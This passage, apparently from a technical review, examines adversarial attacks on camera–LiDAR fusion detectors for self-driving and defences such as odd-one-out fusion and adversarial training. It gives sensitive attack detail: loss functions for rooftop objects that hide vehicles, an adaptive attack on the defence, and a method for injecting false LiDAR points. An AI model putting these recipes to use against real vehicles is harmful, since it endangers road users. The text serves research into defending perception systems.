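Without adversarial training, the figure was 0%. Adversarial training on video alone, the most vulnerable input, did worse than training on all three inputs in three of the four cases, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' preference for joint training. But it still did far better than no adversarial training. Attacking all inputs during training hardly changed clean accuracy, which was 78.83% with FGSM-RS and 77.92% for the undefended classifier. One-step training can therefore work well in a network with several inputs, at least when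 the task is classification and the attacker changes extracted features instead of pixels and laser points.

The third row suggests that training a detector against whichever sensor is currently weaker, as an adversarial version of Kim and Ghosh's method would, can backfire. Zhang and colleagues recalculated each input's share of the attack budget during training, and the result was much worse than with an equal attack in all four cases. They argue that shifting budgets conflict with methods that reuse perturbations from earlier passes through the data. But FGSM-RS, the only version they list as not using information from earlier passes, also lost 20 points.

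## Three inputs and a network that looks for the odd one out

Wang and colleagues found that retraining a whole detector on attacked inputs had side effects. Yang and colleagues retrained only the part that combines the inputs, so that it could identify and exclude the one an attacker had changed. This requires at least three inputs, because if an attacker changes one, the other two should still agree with each other.

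### A detector with three inputs

For driving, they built a 2D detector that takes three inputs from each KITTI frame:

- the colour image
- a depth map made from the LiDAR points
- a second depth map, which a separate neural network estimates from the small differences between the views of two side-by-side cameras (stereo)

All three inputs are grids of 1280 × 380 pixels. Each goes through its own feature extractor, and a fusion layer then combines the three sets of features location by location before the final layer predicts boxes. This is late fusion in Wang and colleagues' terminology.

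The attack used ten steps of PGD on one input at a time to maximise the detector's ordinary training loss, which covers box positions as well as confidences. The budget for each of the three inputs was 16/256 of the value range, or about 16 levels of an 8-bit image.

The same budget can apply to every input, seemingly without comparing pixel levels with metres, because the attacker writes new values straight into the depth maps and moves no laser points. If a map stores distances from 0 to 80 m on a linear scale, this budget lets the attacker change the depth at every pixel by 5 m, whereas Wang and colleagues let points move by 0.3 m in training. Yang and colleagues don't give the scale of their depth maps, so the exact ratio is unknown, but their LiDAR attack was probably far stronger.

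With plain concatenation of the features and ordinary training, the detector had an average precision of 93.5 for moderately difficult cars. This fell to 14.3 when the attacker changed the image, 1.58 when they changed the LiDAR depth map and 3.57 when they changed the stereo depth map.

### Why two clean inputs don't outvote one

Yang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the three inputs and averaged their raw outputs, which is close to taking a vote. This did no better than concatenation, even though two of the three inputs were clean. It scored 12.6, 3.16 and 3.08 under the three attacks.

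As in AVOD, one extreme value can drag down an average, even with a second clean input. Suppose each input gives a raw score of 3 for "car", and the detector reports a car when the average is positive. If an attack changes one score to −12, the average is (3 + 3 − 12)/3 = −2, and the detector misses the car. The median is still 3, so using it would resist this attack, but it would also discard evidence that only one sensor can supply, such as the colour of a traffic light. Yang and colleagues did not include a median in their comparison.

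Another experiment suggests that the attacker doesn't even have to take the clean inputs into account. It used EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos filmed by people cooking. The network has to name the action from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on single-input classifiers and then fed the perturbed inputs to the three-input network. Its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.4% or less, whichever input they changed. The attack had pushed the features from one input so far that the contents of the other two did not matter.

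Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage for fusion over single-input networks on KITTI or EPIC-Kitchens. These results look much worse for fusion than those of Wang and colleagues, but the budgets probably explain much of the difference. Sixteen levels is eight times the budget Wang and colleagues used in training, and every detector did badly at the largest budgets in their tests.

The two studies also disagree about where to join the inputs. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion before adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary tests, so they worked only on late fusion. In one of these tests, the network classified short videos from three frames, one of which the attacker had changed. Early fusion got 20.8% right and late fusion 62.0%, although their clean scores were similar (70.2% and 73.0%). Yang and colleagues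 attribute this gap to early fusion letting the attacked input influence the features that the network extracts from the clean ones. That makes sense, but three frames of one video are nearly identical, unlike an image and a laser scan. I don't expect either ranking to hold for fusion detectors in general.

### Finding the attacked input and leaving it out

The defence starts from a network that already works on clean data, and changes how it combines the features:

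1. The three feature extractors process their inputs as before. Their weights stay frozen throughout.
2. A small "odd-one-out" network takes all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: that the image is under attack, that the LiDAR depth map is, that the stereo depth map is, or that none of them is. With k inputs there are k + 1 probabilities.
3. Four small fusion branches each combine the features in a different way. Three of them leave out one input each, and the fourth uses everything.
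4. The fusion layer adds up the outputs of the branches, weighting each by the matching probability.

In symbols, with z for the extracted features, eᵢ for the branch that leaves out input i, and oᵢ for the probability that input i is under attack, the fused output is

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

The last branch (i = k + 1) uses all the inputs, and its weight is the probability that all of them are clean. On KITTI, the layers process each location of the feature grid separately, so the four probabilities can vary across the scene.

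Here is the sum for one location on a car while the LiDAR depth map is under attack. The numbers are invented, and a positive total means the detector finds the car.

| Branch | Inputs it uses | Its output for "car" | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image | LiDAR, stereo | −5 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Without LiDAR | Image, stereo | 4 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Without stereo | Image, LiDAR | −5 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
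| All inputs | Image, LiDAR, stereo | −2 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 3.61 |

Three of the four branches use the attacked input, so the result depends on the branch weights. With weights of 0.3 for each of the first three branches and 0.1 for the last, the total would be −2.0 and the detector would miss the car.

Even good weights leave the attacked input some influence. If the attacker could drive the three affected branches to −200, their combined weight of 0.05 would contribute −10, more than cancelling the 3.8 from the clean branch. Using only the most probable branch would prevent this, but a hard choice blocks the gradients needed for training. Yang and colleagues instead rely on training to keep the affected branches from producing such extreme outputs.

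Each training update uses a clean frame and three attacked versions of it, one for each input. It adds up two kinds of loss over the four versions. The first is the detection loss. The second penalises the odd-one-out network for giving a low probability to the right answer, which is known because the training program made the attack itself:

$$-\log o(z)_{k+1} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i$$

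Here zᵢ* denotes the features extracted from the attacked version of input i, and z₋ᵢ denotes the clean features from the other inputs. The program computes every attack against the complete defended network, including the odd-one-out part, so the attacks change as the defence improves. Training includes attacks on every input, which avoids the situation in which Wang and colleagues saw harm to the other sensor.

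The KITTI feature extractors have 201.1 million parameters and the fusion part has 6.8 million, so robust training changes only about 3.3% of the network. Yang and colleagues present this as a large saving over adversarial training of the whole network. Training only the fusion part does save memory and updates, but each attack still needs gradients that run back through the frozen extractors to the input. If training used ten PGD steps, as the tests did, each frame needed thirty backward passes before an update. The saving in parameters is also much smaller on EPIC-Kitchens, where the fusion part has 57.9 million of the network's 88.7 million parameters, or 65%.

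### Results on KITTI

The table gives average precision for moderately difficult cars. The oracle is a set of three detectors, each trained on clean data with one input missing. It represents a defence that always ignores the right input.

| Fusion method | Clean | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| Mean | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
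| Latent ensemble layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
| Gating, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defended detector lost at most 5.5 points to any attack and stayed within 5.4 points of the oracle. Its attacked scores ranged from 71.1 to 76.8 for pedestrians, against a clean score of 79.9, and from 82.3 to 85.8 for cyclists, against a clean score of 85.4.

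Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer, whose weights can't adapt to the scene, scored lower than plain concatenation under image attack and lost 22 points on clean data. The comparison may be a little unfair, because Kim and Ghosh also trained the feature extractors, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

The gating method, which comes from earlier work on corrupted sensors, multiplies each input's features by factors that depend on the inputs, so it can reduce the influence of an attacked input. Under attack, it kept roughly half to two-thirds of its clean score. It learns these factors only from the detection loss, whereas the odd-one-out network also learns from labels that identify the attacked input.

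Those labels seem to matter a great deal. In the supplement, Yang and colleagues kept the branches but replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one, and the car scores under attack were 17.9, 1.8 and 1.1, about the same as with no defence. The extra branches and the attacked training data give almost no protection unless the network has information about which branch to use.

The trained odd-one-out network was correct on 96.2% of clean data. It was correct 93.5% of the time when the image was attacked, 98.2% when the LiDAR depth map was attacked, and 98.0% when the stereo depth map was attacked. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The errors on clean data are fairly harmless, because wrongly dropping one clean input leaves two that work almost as well.

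A version that compared the finished boxes and confidences of three single-input detectors did worse. Its detection rates under attack were between 86.8% and 94.4%, and the car scores fell to between 77.6 and 83.1. With the stereo input under attack, the score for cyclists was 44.9, compared with 84.7 for the main version. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extracted features contain context that the boxes lack. A system that fuses finished boxes from separate detectors may therefore have less information for checking whether the detectors agree.

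On KITTI, the defence lowered the clean score for all three classes, by 2.9 points for cars, although the paper's abstract states that it does not degrade clean performance. The supplement compares detectors with and without the defence on three splits of the validation data, after equal amounts of training. The undefended detector scored 92.8 ± 1.3 for cars and the defended one 91.3 ± 2.7, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the difference is not significant. But three splits are too few to rule out a loss of a point or two, and some of the variation comes from differences between the scenes in the splits. Comparing the two detectors split by split would remove that variation. Any loss is small compared with the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on Waymo.

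The defence is harder to compare with adversarial training of the whole network, because Yang and colleagues report that comparison only for sentiment analysis, where the classifier uses a speaker's words, voice and face to judge whether a film review is positive. Adversarial training gave slightly better accuracy than the defence under attack (74.38% against 73.18% with the audio changed, for example) but much worse accuracy on clean data (61.23% against 82.03%). An attack should not raise the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 61% to 74%. The network may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, since training attacks use that label to compute the perturbation. If so, its accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness.

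### Redundancy, or signs of tampering?

Yang and colleagues attribute the success on KITTI to redundancy. Each KITTI input is nearly sufficient alone. A detector using only the image, the LiDAR depth map or the stereo depth map scored 92.9, 87.0 and 88.3 respectively for cars, compared with 93.5 for all three. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best single input reached 19.0% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for all three.

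The defence worked less well there. Its detection rate was 73.4% for attacks on the picture and 66.8% for clean inputs, so it wrongly flagged about a third of clean clips as attacked. Action-recognition accuracy was 16.8% with the picture under attack, compared with 21.9% for the oracle. Detection rates for sentiment analysis were in between, from 86.4% to 95.3%.

We would expect this ordering if the odd-one-out network compares the inputs, because it is hard to tell that the picture doesn't match the sound and motion if those two have little in common. But the network is trained on attacked features throughout, so it could instead learn what PGD does to the features of one input without comparing that input with the others. KITTI would then be easier because the attack budget for images was twice as large there as on EPIC-Kitchens and may have left clearer traces.

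Replacing the image with a clean image of a different street, as Park and colleagues did with AVOD, would help distinguish the two explanations. A network that compares inputs should detect the swap, but one that detects traces of PGD should not, because nothing in the image is abnormal. The second kind of network should also do worse against an attack that leaves different traces. Yang and colleagues report no such swap test. I suspect their network does some of both, but I would most like to see this experiment because it bears on whether the third input is needed. A network could detect PGD traces with only two inputs, but it could not find the odd one out by comparing them.

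### What the attacks covered

Defences against adversarial attacks have often failed when tested later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and that no standard method is enough.

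Yang and colleagues computed the attacks in their main test against the finished defence, which is a basic requirement. Because the weights vary smoothly, gradients can pass through the odd-one-out network to the input. On EPIC-Kitchens, a weaker test, with perturbations computed on a single-input classifier for the picture, showed little difference between the gating method, which kept 22.7% accuracy, and odd-one-out fusion, which kept 24.5%. Against attacks on the full network, gating fell to 6.2% and odd-one-out fusion to 16.8%.

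They tried two more attacks on EPIC-Kitchens. One changed the extracted features directly instead of the input, and the other pushed the network toward a randomly chosen action. The defence worked about as well as in the main test, with accuracies between 17.5% and 27.7%. They ran neither attack on KITTI, where they tested only one attack, with one budget and ten steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image. A separate average for each attack can understate the damage from an attacker who picks the best attack for each frame, just as a separate average for each sensor can understate the damage from an attacker who can switch sensors between scenes.

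Ordinary PGD may be poorly suited to attacking this defence. The attack can do harm by corrupting the branches or by misleading the odd-one-out network. If that network turns its raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, the derivative of a probability o with respect to its own score is o(1 − o). This is 0.25 when o is 0.5, but only 0.001 when o is 0.999. When the network is very confident, the gradient therefore contains little information about how to mislead it, and PGD mostly corrupts the branches instead. That may make the attack easier to spot.

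An attacker who knew this could add a term for the odd-one-out network to the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta, x_{-i}), y\big) + \lambda \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_j, \qquad j \ne i$$

The first part is the usual attack on input i. The second rewards a high probability for a wrong answer j, and λ sets its importance. For an attack on the image, j could be "none" or the LiDAR depth map. If j is the LiDAR map, the defence discards a clean input and relies on the branch that combines the attacked image with the stereo map. The logarithm cancels the small factor in the gradient, so the attack gets a usable signal even when the network is confident. Yang and colleagues report no attack of this kind. I would want to see one, with more steps and several budgets, before relying on the figure of 85.1.

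### Three inputs, but not three independent sensors

The choice of inputs also makes the KITTI task easier. Two of the three are depth maps of the same scene, so an attack on either should stand out against the other. An attack on the image should be harder to detect, because the network has to check whether colours and textures match distances. Consistent with this, the detection rate and the car score were both lowest for image attacks. However, the defended detector was about as far from the oracle under LiDAR attacks as under image attacks, which does not fit as well.

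A more serious problem is that the image and the stereo map share a camera. The colour image is normally one of the two views that software uses to compute stereo depth, so tampering with that camera's view would change both inputs. Yang and colleagues attacked each input as if the others could not change. They justify studying attacks on a single input by arguing that several inputs rarely fail together, particularly if the physical sensors are not coupled, but the image and the stereo map are coupled.

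There is therefore good evidence that the defence works against attacks on the LiDAR or the second camera, each of which affects only one input. An attack on the shared camera corrupts two of the three inputs and leaves only the LiDAR map clean. The two corrupted inputs would not necessarily show the same false scene, so the odd-one-out network might still detect a problem, but it was not trained on cases with two corrupted inputs. Yang and colleagues list attacks on several inputs at once as future work.

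### What changes with two sources

Most camera–LiDAR detectors have only two inputs, and Yang and colleagues limit their claims to three or more. The formula could still be used with two, giving three probabilities and three branches: LiDAR only, camera only, and both. But when two inputs disagree, there is no majority to show which is the odd one out.

Suppose the image indicates a car and the LiDAR doesn't. An attacker may have hidden a real car from the LiDAR, or added a fake car to the image of an empty road. The two inputs look the same in either case, so even a network that has learned to compare them well cannot tell which one was attacked.

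A designer can still choose which mistake to risk. If the detector accepts any car that either sensor supports, an attacker must corrupt both sensors to hide a real car but only one to create a fake car. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. In traffic, missing a real car is usually worse than braking for a fake one, but sudden braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

To do better, the system needs other evidence that one of the sensors is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues recommend consistency checks between camera and radar, a separate estimate of each sensor's current reliability, and a safe way to keep operating when one degrades badly. A blurred image, for example, can be recognised without the radar. A PGD perturbation is designed to be small and may be much harder to detect from the image alone, so it matters whether the odd-one-out network can recognise one without comparing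 inputs.

Inputs can also disagree when no pixels or points have been altered. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called DejaVu that only delays the data. A LiDAR scan that arrived one frame late reduced the mAP of a 3D detector by 88.5%. The data in such a scan is unaltered, so checking the scan alone for tampering would find nothing, but comparing it with the camera image might reveal the mismatch.

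Adding radar would give many vehicles a third sensor that shares no hardware with the other two. But radar returns are sparse and have less in common with an image than KITTI's two depth maps have with each other. The weaker results on EPIC-Kitchens may therefore better indicate how well odd-one-out fusion would work with radar. A third sensor also helps only if the attacker can corrupt just one sensor. The same survey describes a 2024 attack that used a single physical object against camera, LiDAR and radar together, which would leave no majority of clean sensors.

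## Simulated objects optimised through one sensor at a time

Software can change one sensor's input and leave the other alone, but a physical object changes both. If someone straps a painted shape to a car's roof, the camera photographs it and the laser hits it. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues argue that perturbations computed separately for each sensor may not match any object that could exist. They instead simulated an object on a car's roof and tested which sensor an attacker has to model to design a harmful one.

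### A painted shape on the roof

Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a detector from *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). MMF was trained to find objects while also estimating the ground surface and filling in missing depth values. It processes the image and LiDAR data in separate branches, then projects the image features into 3D and joins them with the LiDAR features. Tu and colleagues used 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a dataset that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

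The object starts as a sphere made of 320 triangles with 162 corners, and each triangle carries a 5 × 5 grid of colours. The optimiser can move the corners and change the colours. Each corner has to stay within 0.8 m of the object's origin in the two horizontal directions and within 0.5 m vertically, so the object can be up to 1.6 m wide and 1 m tall. Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

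1. Fit a car shape to the laser points of the host vehicle to find its roof, and place the object there.
2. Trace the LiDAR's beams and add a point wherever one hits the object. If a new point and an existing one block each other, keep the nearer.
3. Draw the object into the image with simulated sunlight, hiding any part that lies behind something closer.
4. Run the detector, compute the attacker's loss, and follow its gradients back to the corners and colours.

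The simulation leaves out shadows, reflections and transparency.

The main term of the loss covers every box b that overlaps the host vehicle's true box b* and has a confidence above 0.1:

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_b -\,\text{IoU}(b, b^*)\,\log\big(1 - \text{score}(b)\big)$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. Lowering the confidence to 0.2 reduces this to 0.18. A second term rewards confident boxes where there is no object, and a third keeps the surface smooth. The optimiser works on the whole dataset at once and produces a single object for all vehicles, which is harder than computing a new perturbation for each frame.

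### Switching off one gradient

The mesh M determines both the image x_I and the point cloud x_L, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dM} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_I}\frac{\partial x_I}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_L}\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial M}$$

For a LiDAR-only attack, Tu and colleagues drop the first part, so the optimiser accounts for how a change of shape affects the detector through the laser points but not through the pixels. For an image-only attack, they drop the second part. In both cases, they still render the finished object into both inputs.

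This differs from the single-source attacks defined earlier, in which every other source stays exactly as recorded. Here the camera also sees an object designed for the LiDAR, and the laser also hits an object designed for the camera. The success rate therefore includes any harm the object does by accident through the other sensor, so it doesn't measure the leverage of one source alone. The study includes an object with random shape and colours to estimate this accidental harm.

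The image attack can also change more variables than the LiDAR attack. Laser points contain no colour in this simulation, so the LiDAR gradient can adjust only the 486 coordinates of the corners. The image gradient can adjust those coordinates and 24,000 colour values.

### Most of the damage comes through the image

Tu and colleagues count a vehicle as hidden if the detector found it with an overlap above 0.7 before the attack and no longer does. A false object is a new box that barely overlaps any real vehicle. The table gives the percentage of vehicles hidden and the percentage of attacks that created at least one false object. The last row is for a detector without a camera.

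| Detector and attack | KITTI: hidden | KITTI: false object | XENITH: hidden | XENITH: false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, random object | 5.68 | 2.01 | 5.06 | 4.15 |
| Fusion, optimised through LiDAR | 7.99 | 2.36 | 9.52 | 6.21 |
| Fusion, optimised through image | 26.06 | 3.40 | 42.81 | 10.78 |
| Fusion, optimised through both | 32.76 | 4.38 | 43.15 | 11.77 |
| LiDAR only, optimised through LiDAR | 31.85 | 4.84 | 23.80 | 10.70 |

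An object optimised through the LiDAR alone hid only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the vehicles than a random object did. An object optimised through the image alone was 80% as effective as the joint attack on KITTI and 99% as effective on XENITH. The recall curves show the same order at different overlap thresholds: recall hardly changed with a random object, fell slightly with the LiDAR-only attack, and fell almost as much with the image-only attack as with the joint attack.

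The jointly optimised objects hid a larger share of vehicles than the LiDAR-only attack, even when tested on a dataset they weren't made for. The object made for KITTI hid 14.20% of vehicles on XENITH, and the one made for XENITH hid 12.64% on KITTI.

Tu and colleagues conclude that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable than LiDAR alone. On XENITH, the joint attack hid 43.15% of vehicles from the fusion detector, MMF, compared with 23.80% for the LiDAR-only detector, but on KITTI the two rates were less than a percentage point apart. The comparison also depends heavily on which LiDAR-only detector is used. In an earlier rooftop study with Tu as first author, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), the attack's success rate on KITTI was 32.3% against PointRCNN, 57.5% against PointPillars and 77.3% against PIXOR, so MMF would look robust if PIXOR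 were the baseline.

The same table shows that fusion made the detector harder to fool through the LiDAR alone. An attacker who optimised only through the LiDAR hid 31.85% of KITTI vehicles from the LiDAR-only detector and 7.99% from the fusion detector. On XENITH, the figures were 23.80% and 9.52%.

### False objects far down the road

Some of the false objects appeared far from the vehicle carrying the mesh because of how the detector maps image features into 3D. *MLOD* (2019) describes a fusion layer of this type. For each cell of the bird's-eye-view grid, the layer finds the nearest LiDAR points, projects them into the image, and takes the image features at those positions.

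A pixel corresponds to a direction but not a distance, so points far apart in the world can be neighbours in the image. Suppose the mesh sits on a car 15 m away, and a laser beam passes 4 cm above it and hits a wall at 60 m. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, that gap is about 5 pixels in the image. If the detector takes the wall point's image features from 5 pixels too low, it attaches the mesh's features to a point 45 m behind the mesh.

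Tu and colleagues give two reasons for such errors. Each image feature summarises a patch of pixels, so the mesh affects features outside its outline. The sensors also record at different times, because the LiDAR sweeps continuously while the camera takes its picture in an instant. If the vehicle is turning at 10 degrees a second and the laser reaches an object 0.05 seconds after the picture, the two sensors' directions to the object differ by half a degree, or about 17 pixels at the same focal length.

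An attack on the image can put a false object at a real LiDAR point far away. Checking that a box contains LiDAR points, as AVOD does, wouldn't remove it, because the points are real and only their image features are wrong.

### What adversarial training repaired

Tu and colleagues tried three defences on XENITH. The simplest compresses the image as a JPEG before detection to remove fine patterns. The second is adversarial training with the rooftop object in both inputs. Because rendering is slow, they kept one object throughout training and updated it five times for every detector update. The third adds feature denoising to that training. After each block of the image branch, an extra layer averages features with others in the image to smooth out isolated disturbances.

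| Defence | Hidden (%) | False object (%) | Either (%) | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 | 84.64 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19 | 9.45 | 49.60 | 84.52 |
| Adversarial training | 7.83 | 8.29 | 14.97 | 84.16 |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.57 | 7.53 | 10.82 | 83.97 |

JPEG compression barely weakened the attack. The paper's explanation is that the object was optimised over many angles and distances, so the attack couldn't rely on the fine detail that compression removes.

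Training with denoising cut the share of hidden vehicles by 92%, to below the share that a random object had hidden from the undefended detector. It cut the rate of false objects by only 36%, to 7.53%. The authors attribute the remaining false objects partly to wrong matches between pixels and laser points, which training on attacks doesn't correct. They suggest that a fusion layer should account for 3D geometry and for when each laser point was recorded. But a random object had already produced false boxes in 4.15% of cases, so some of the remaining false objects may have little to do with the attack.

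Performance on clean data fell by less than 0.7 points, far less than the YOLOv4 detectors lost when trained against bounded pixel perturbations across the whole image. The rooftop object covers a small part of the scene, so training has to change the detector much less. The protection is narrow for the same reason, and Tu and colleagues warn that it may not extend to perturbations unlike those used in training.

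Much of the gain may also come simply from training the detector on cars with objects on their roofs. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, training PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs lowered the attack's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4%, compared with 10.8% for adversarial training. The fusion study has no detector trained on random objects, so its results can't separate this effect from that of adversarial training.

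### A sphere, a shape and a coat of paint

*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment on two detectors with public code. Frustum-PointNet is a cascaded detector, in which the image detector YOLOv3 first draws 2D boxes around cars and a second network then looks for each car among the laser points behind its box. EPNet is a fusion detector that attaches image features to individual laser points at several stages.

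Their object also starts as a sphere with 162 corners, but it is smaller. It has to fit in an 80 cm cube for Frustum-PointNet, and can be up to 120 cm wide and 80 cm tall for EPNet. Each corner has one colour and the triangles blend the colours of their corners, so the texture has 486 values, as many as the shape.

The EPNet attacks isolated the sensors through the object's properties. The LiDAR-only attack optimised the shape and kept it grey, while the image-only attack optimised the colours and kept it a sphere. The image-only attack isolates its sensor more cleanly than the gradient-switching version because repainting a sphere doesn't change where the laser hits it, so any extra damage compared with a grey sphere must come through the camera. The Frustum-PointNet attacks put the object into only one input at a time.

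The table gives the percentage of KITTI cars hidden and the average precision for moderately difficult cars, measured in the bird's-eye view:

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet: hidden | Average precision | EPNet: hidden | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.08 | – | 88.83 |
| Grey sphere | 24.39 | 51.46 | 5.45 | 87.47 |
| LiDAR-only attack | 34.24 | 37.79 | 5.91 | 87.02 |
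| Image-only attack | 42.80 | 36.17 | 48.64 | 41.32 |
| Both | 55.60 | 23.52 | 63.19 | 25.63 |

Compared with a plain sphere, shaping the object to fool the LiDAR raised the share of cars hidden from EPNet by less than half a percentage point. Painting the sphere raised it by 43 points. The colours and the shape had the same number of adjustable values, so the image attack's advantage doesn't depend on the much richer texture that Tu and colleagues used.

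LiDAR-only attacks worked far better on the cascaded detector, but much of this difference did not come from optimisation. An ordinary grey sphere already made Frustum-PointNet miss a quarter of the cars. Abdelfattah and colleagues explain that its second network was trained on narrow slices of the scene that mostly contain just a car, with few examples of objects on or near one. This network also treats every slice as containing a car and always returns a box, so an attack on the LiDAR points succeeds by making the box's position or size wrong rather than by removing it.

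*SABER* (2025) says rooftop studies like these showed how efficient image attacks are, but calls their approach invasive because it alters the target vehicle's shape. It also notes that the studies used a single camera view.

### Why the same features protect and endanger

Abdelfattah and colleagues offer two explanations for EPNet's resistance to LiDAR-only attacks. Its image features may compensate for bad LiDAR data, and it makes many proposals for each car, all of which the attacker has to suppress. PointRCNN helps to separate these explanations because it makes proposals in much the same way but doesn't use a camera. The 2020 rooftop attack hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN, while the LiDAR-only attack hid 5.91% from EPNet. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different objects and optimisers, but it suggests that the image features account for much of the protection. MMF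 was also more resistant than the LiDAR-only detector.

Extending the averaging example used for AVOD shows how one input can have both effects. The fusion detector again reports a car when the mean of its two features exceeds 0.3, and a LiDAR-only detector applies the same threshold to its LiDAR feature. Both features are 1.0 for a clean car. An unusual shape lowers the LiDAR feature to 0.1, and paint can lower the image feature much further:

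| Object | LiDAR feature | Image feature | LiDAR-only detector | Fusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual shape | 0.1 | 1.0 | Missed | 0.55, detected |
| Strong paint | 1.0 | −1.0 | Detected | 0, missed |
| Weak paint | 1.0 | −0.2 | Detected | 0.40, detected |
| Weak paint and unusual shape | 0.1 | −0.2 | Missed | −0.05, missed |

A clean image can compensate for the damaged LiDAR feature only if the detector gives image features some weight, and that weight also lets a painted object lower the average. Fusion therefore helps against an attacker who can only disturb the LiDAR, but makes the detector more vulnerable to one who can only paint. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fusion is Not Enough* that the weakest link of a fusion detector is its most vulnerable sensor. This describes the painting attack well but leaves out the protection fusion gives against LiDAR-only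 attacks.

The last two rows of the example also resemble EPNet's results. Optimising the shape hid 0.5 points more cars when the object was grey, but 14.6 points more when the attacker also optimised the colours. The LiDAR damage mattered much more once the image could no longer compensate for it. MMF shows a smaller difference of the same kind on KITTI, where LiDAR optimisation added 2.3 points over a random object and 6.7 points over image optimisation alone. On XENITH the pattern is reversed (4.5 points and 0.3), perhaps because the image-only attack there had also changed the shape.

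EPNet also contains a part that should have limited the harm from bad images. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *EPNet*, were concerned that poor lighting or an obstructed view would produce misleading image features, so they multiply those features by a weight between 0 and 1 before attaching them to each point:

$$w = \sigma\big(W \tanh(U F_P + V F_I)\big), \qquad F = F_P \,\|\, w F_I$$

F_P is the point's LiDAR feature and F_I is its image feature. The double bar means concatenation. W, U and V are learned weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A w of 0.1 scales the image feature to a tenth of its value.

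The painted sphere attack succeeded despite this weight. One likely reason is that w depends partly on F_I, so an attacker who controls the image feature can also raise the weight the network gives it. EPNet also has no matching weight for the LiDAR feature, so it can reduce the influence of the image feature only.

### Points that no object could return

The protection against LiDAR-only attacks depended on how much the attacker can do to the LiDAR. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) studied a roadside attacker who fires laser pulses at a passing vehicle's LiDAR to create false points. The attack leaves the image untouched, so it is a single-source attack in the strict sense.

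They attacked MVX-Net, which looks up each laser point's position in the image and appends the image features found there. The attack adds points in a space 3.6 m long, 3.6 m wide and 1 m high above the car to hide. To keep the points within what laser equipment might achieve, they imposed three limits:

- Each laser beam can record at most one point.
- The points have to lie at the fixed vertical angles of the LiDAR's beams.
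- All the points have to fall within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, because the attacker can't cover the sensor's whole field of view.

The optimiser assigns each point a random direction, then uses gradients to move the point closer or farther along its beam. If the detector still finds the car, the optimiser can start again with new directions.

On 100 randomly chosen KITTI cars, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with 20 points and 99% with 200, with smaller gains beyond about 100 points. Distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, which return more laser points of their own. Cars straight ahead, which a vehicle is most likely to run into, were easier to hide than cars off to the side.

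A success rate of 99% is far above the 5.91% for EPNet and 7.99% for MMF. The attacker's freedom probably explains more of this gap than the architecture does, because EPNet and MVX-Net both attach image features to individual points. Abdelfattah and colleagues' object has to be one smooth solid in a space of about 1.2 cubic metres, while injected points can float separately anywhere in 13 cubic metres. Yang, Ji and colleagues also computed new points for each car and allowed repeated attempts, whereas the rooftop studies used the same object for every car.

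Attaching image features to laser points also gives a LiDAR attacker some influence over how the network uses a clean image. A false point above a car's roof picks up features from whatever the camera sees in that direction, such as a tree or the sky. These features accurately describe the background, so they add no evidence for the car.

The experiment shows that a clean image isn't enough to protect a fusion detector from a strong LiDAR attack. Yang, Ji and colleagues didn't attack a LiDAR-only detector with the same points, so we can't tell whether the image helped at all. They also report no test with random points, so some of the 39% may be due to clutter above the car. They ran the whole attack in software, without firing a laser at a real LiDAR.

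### Swapping one sensor's view of the object

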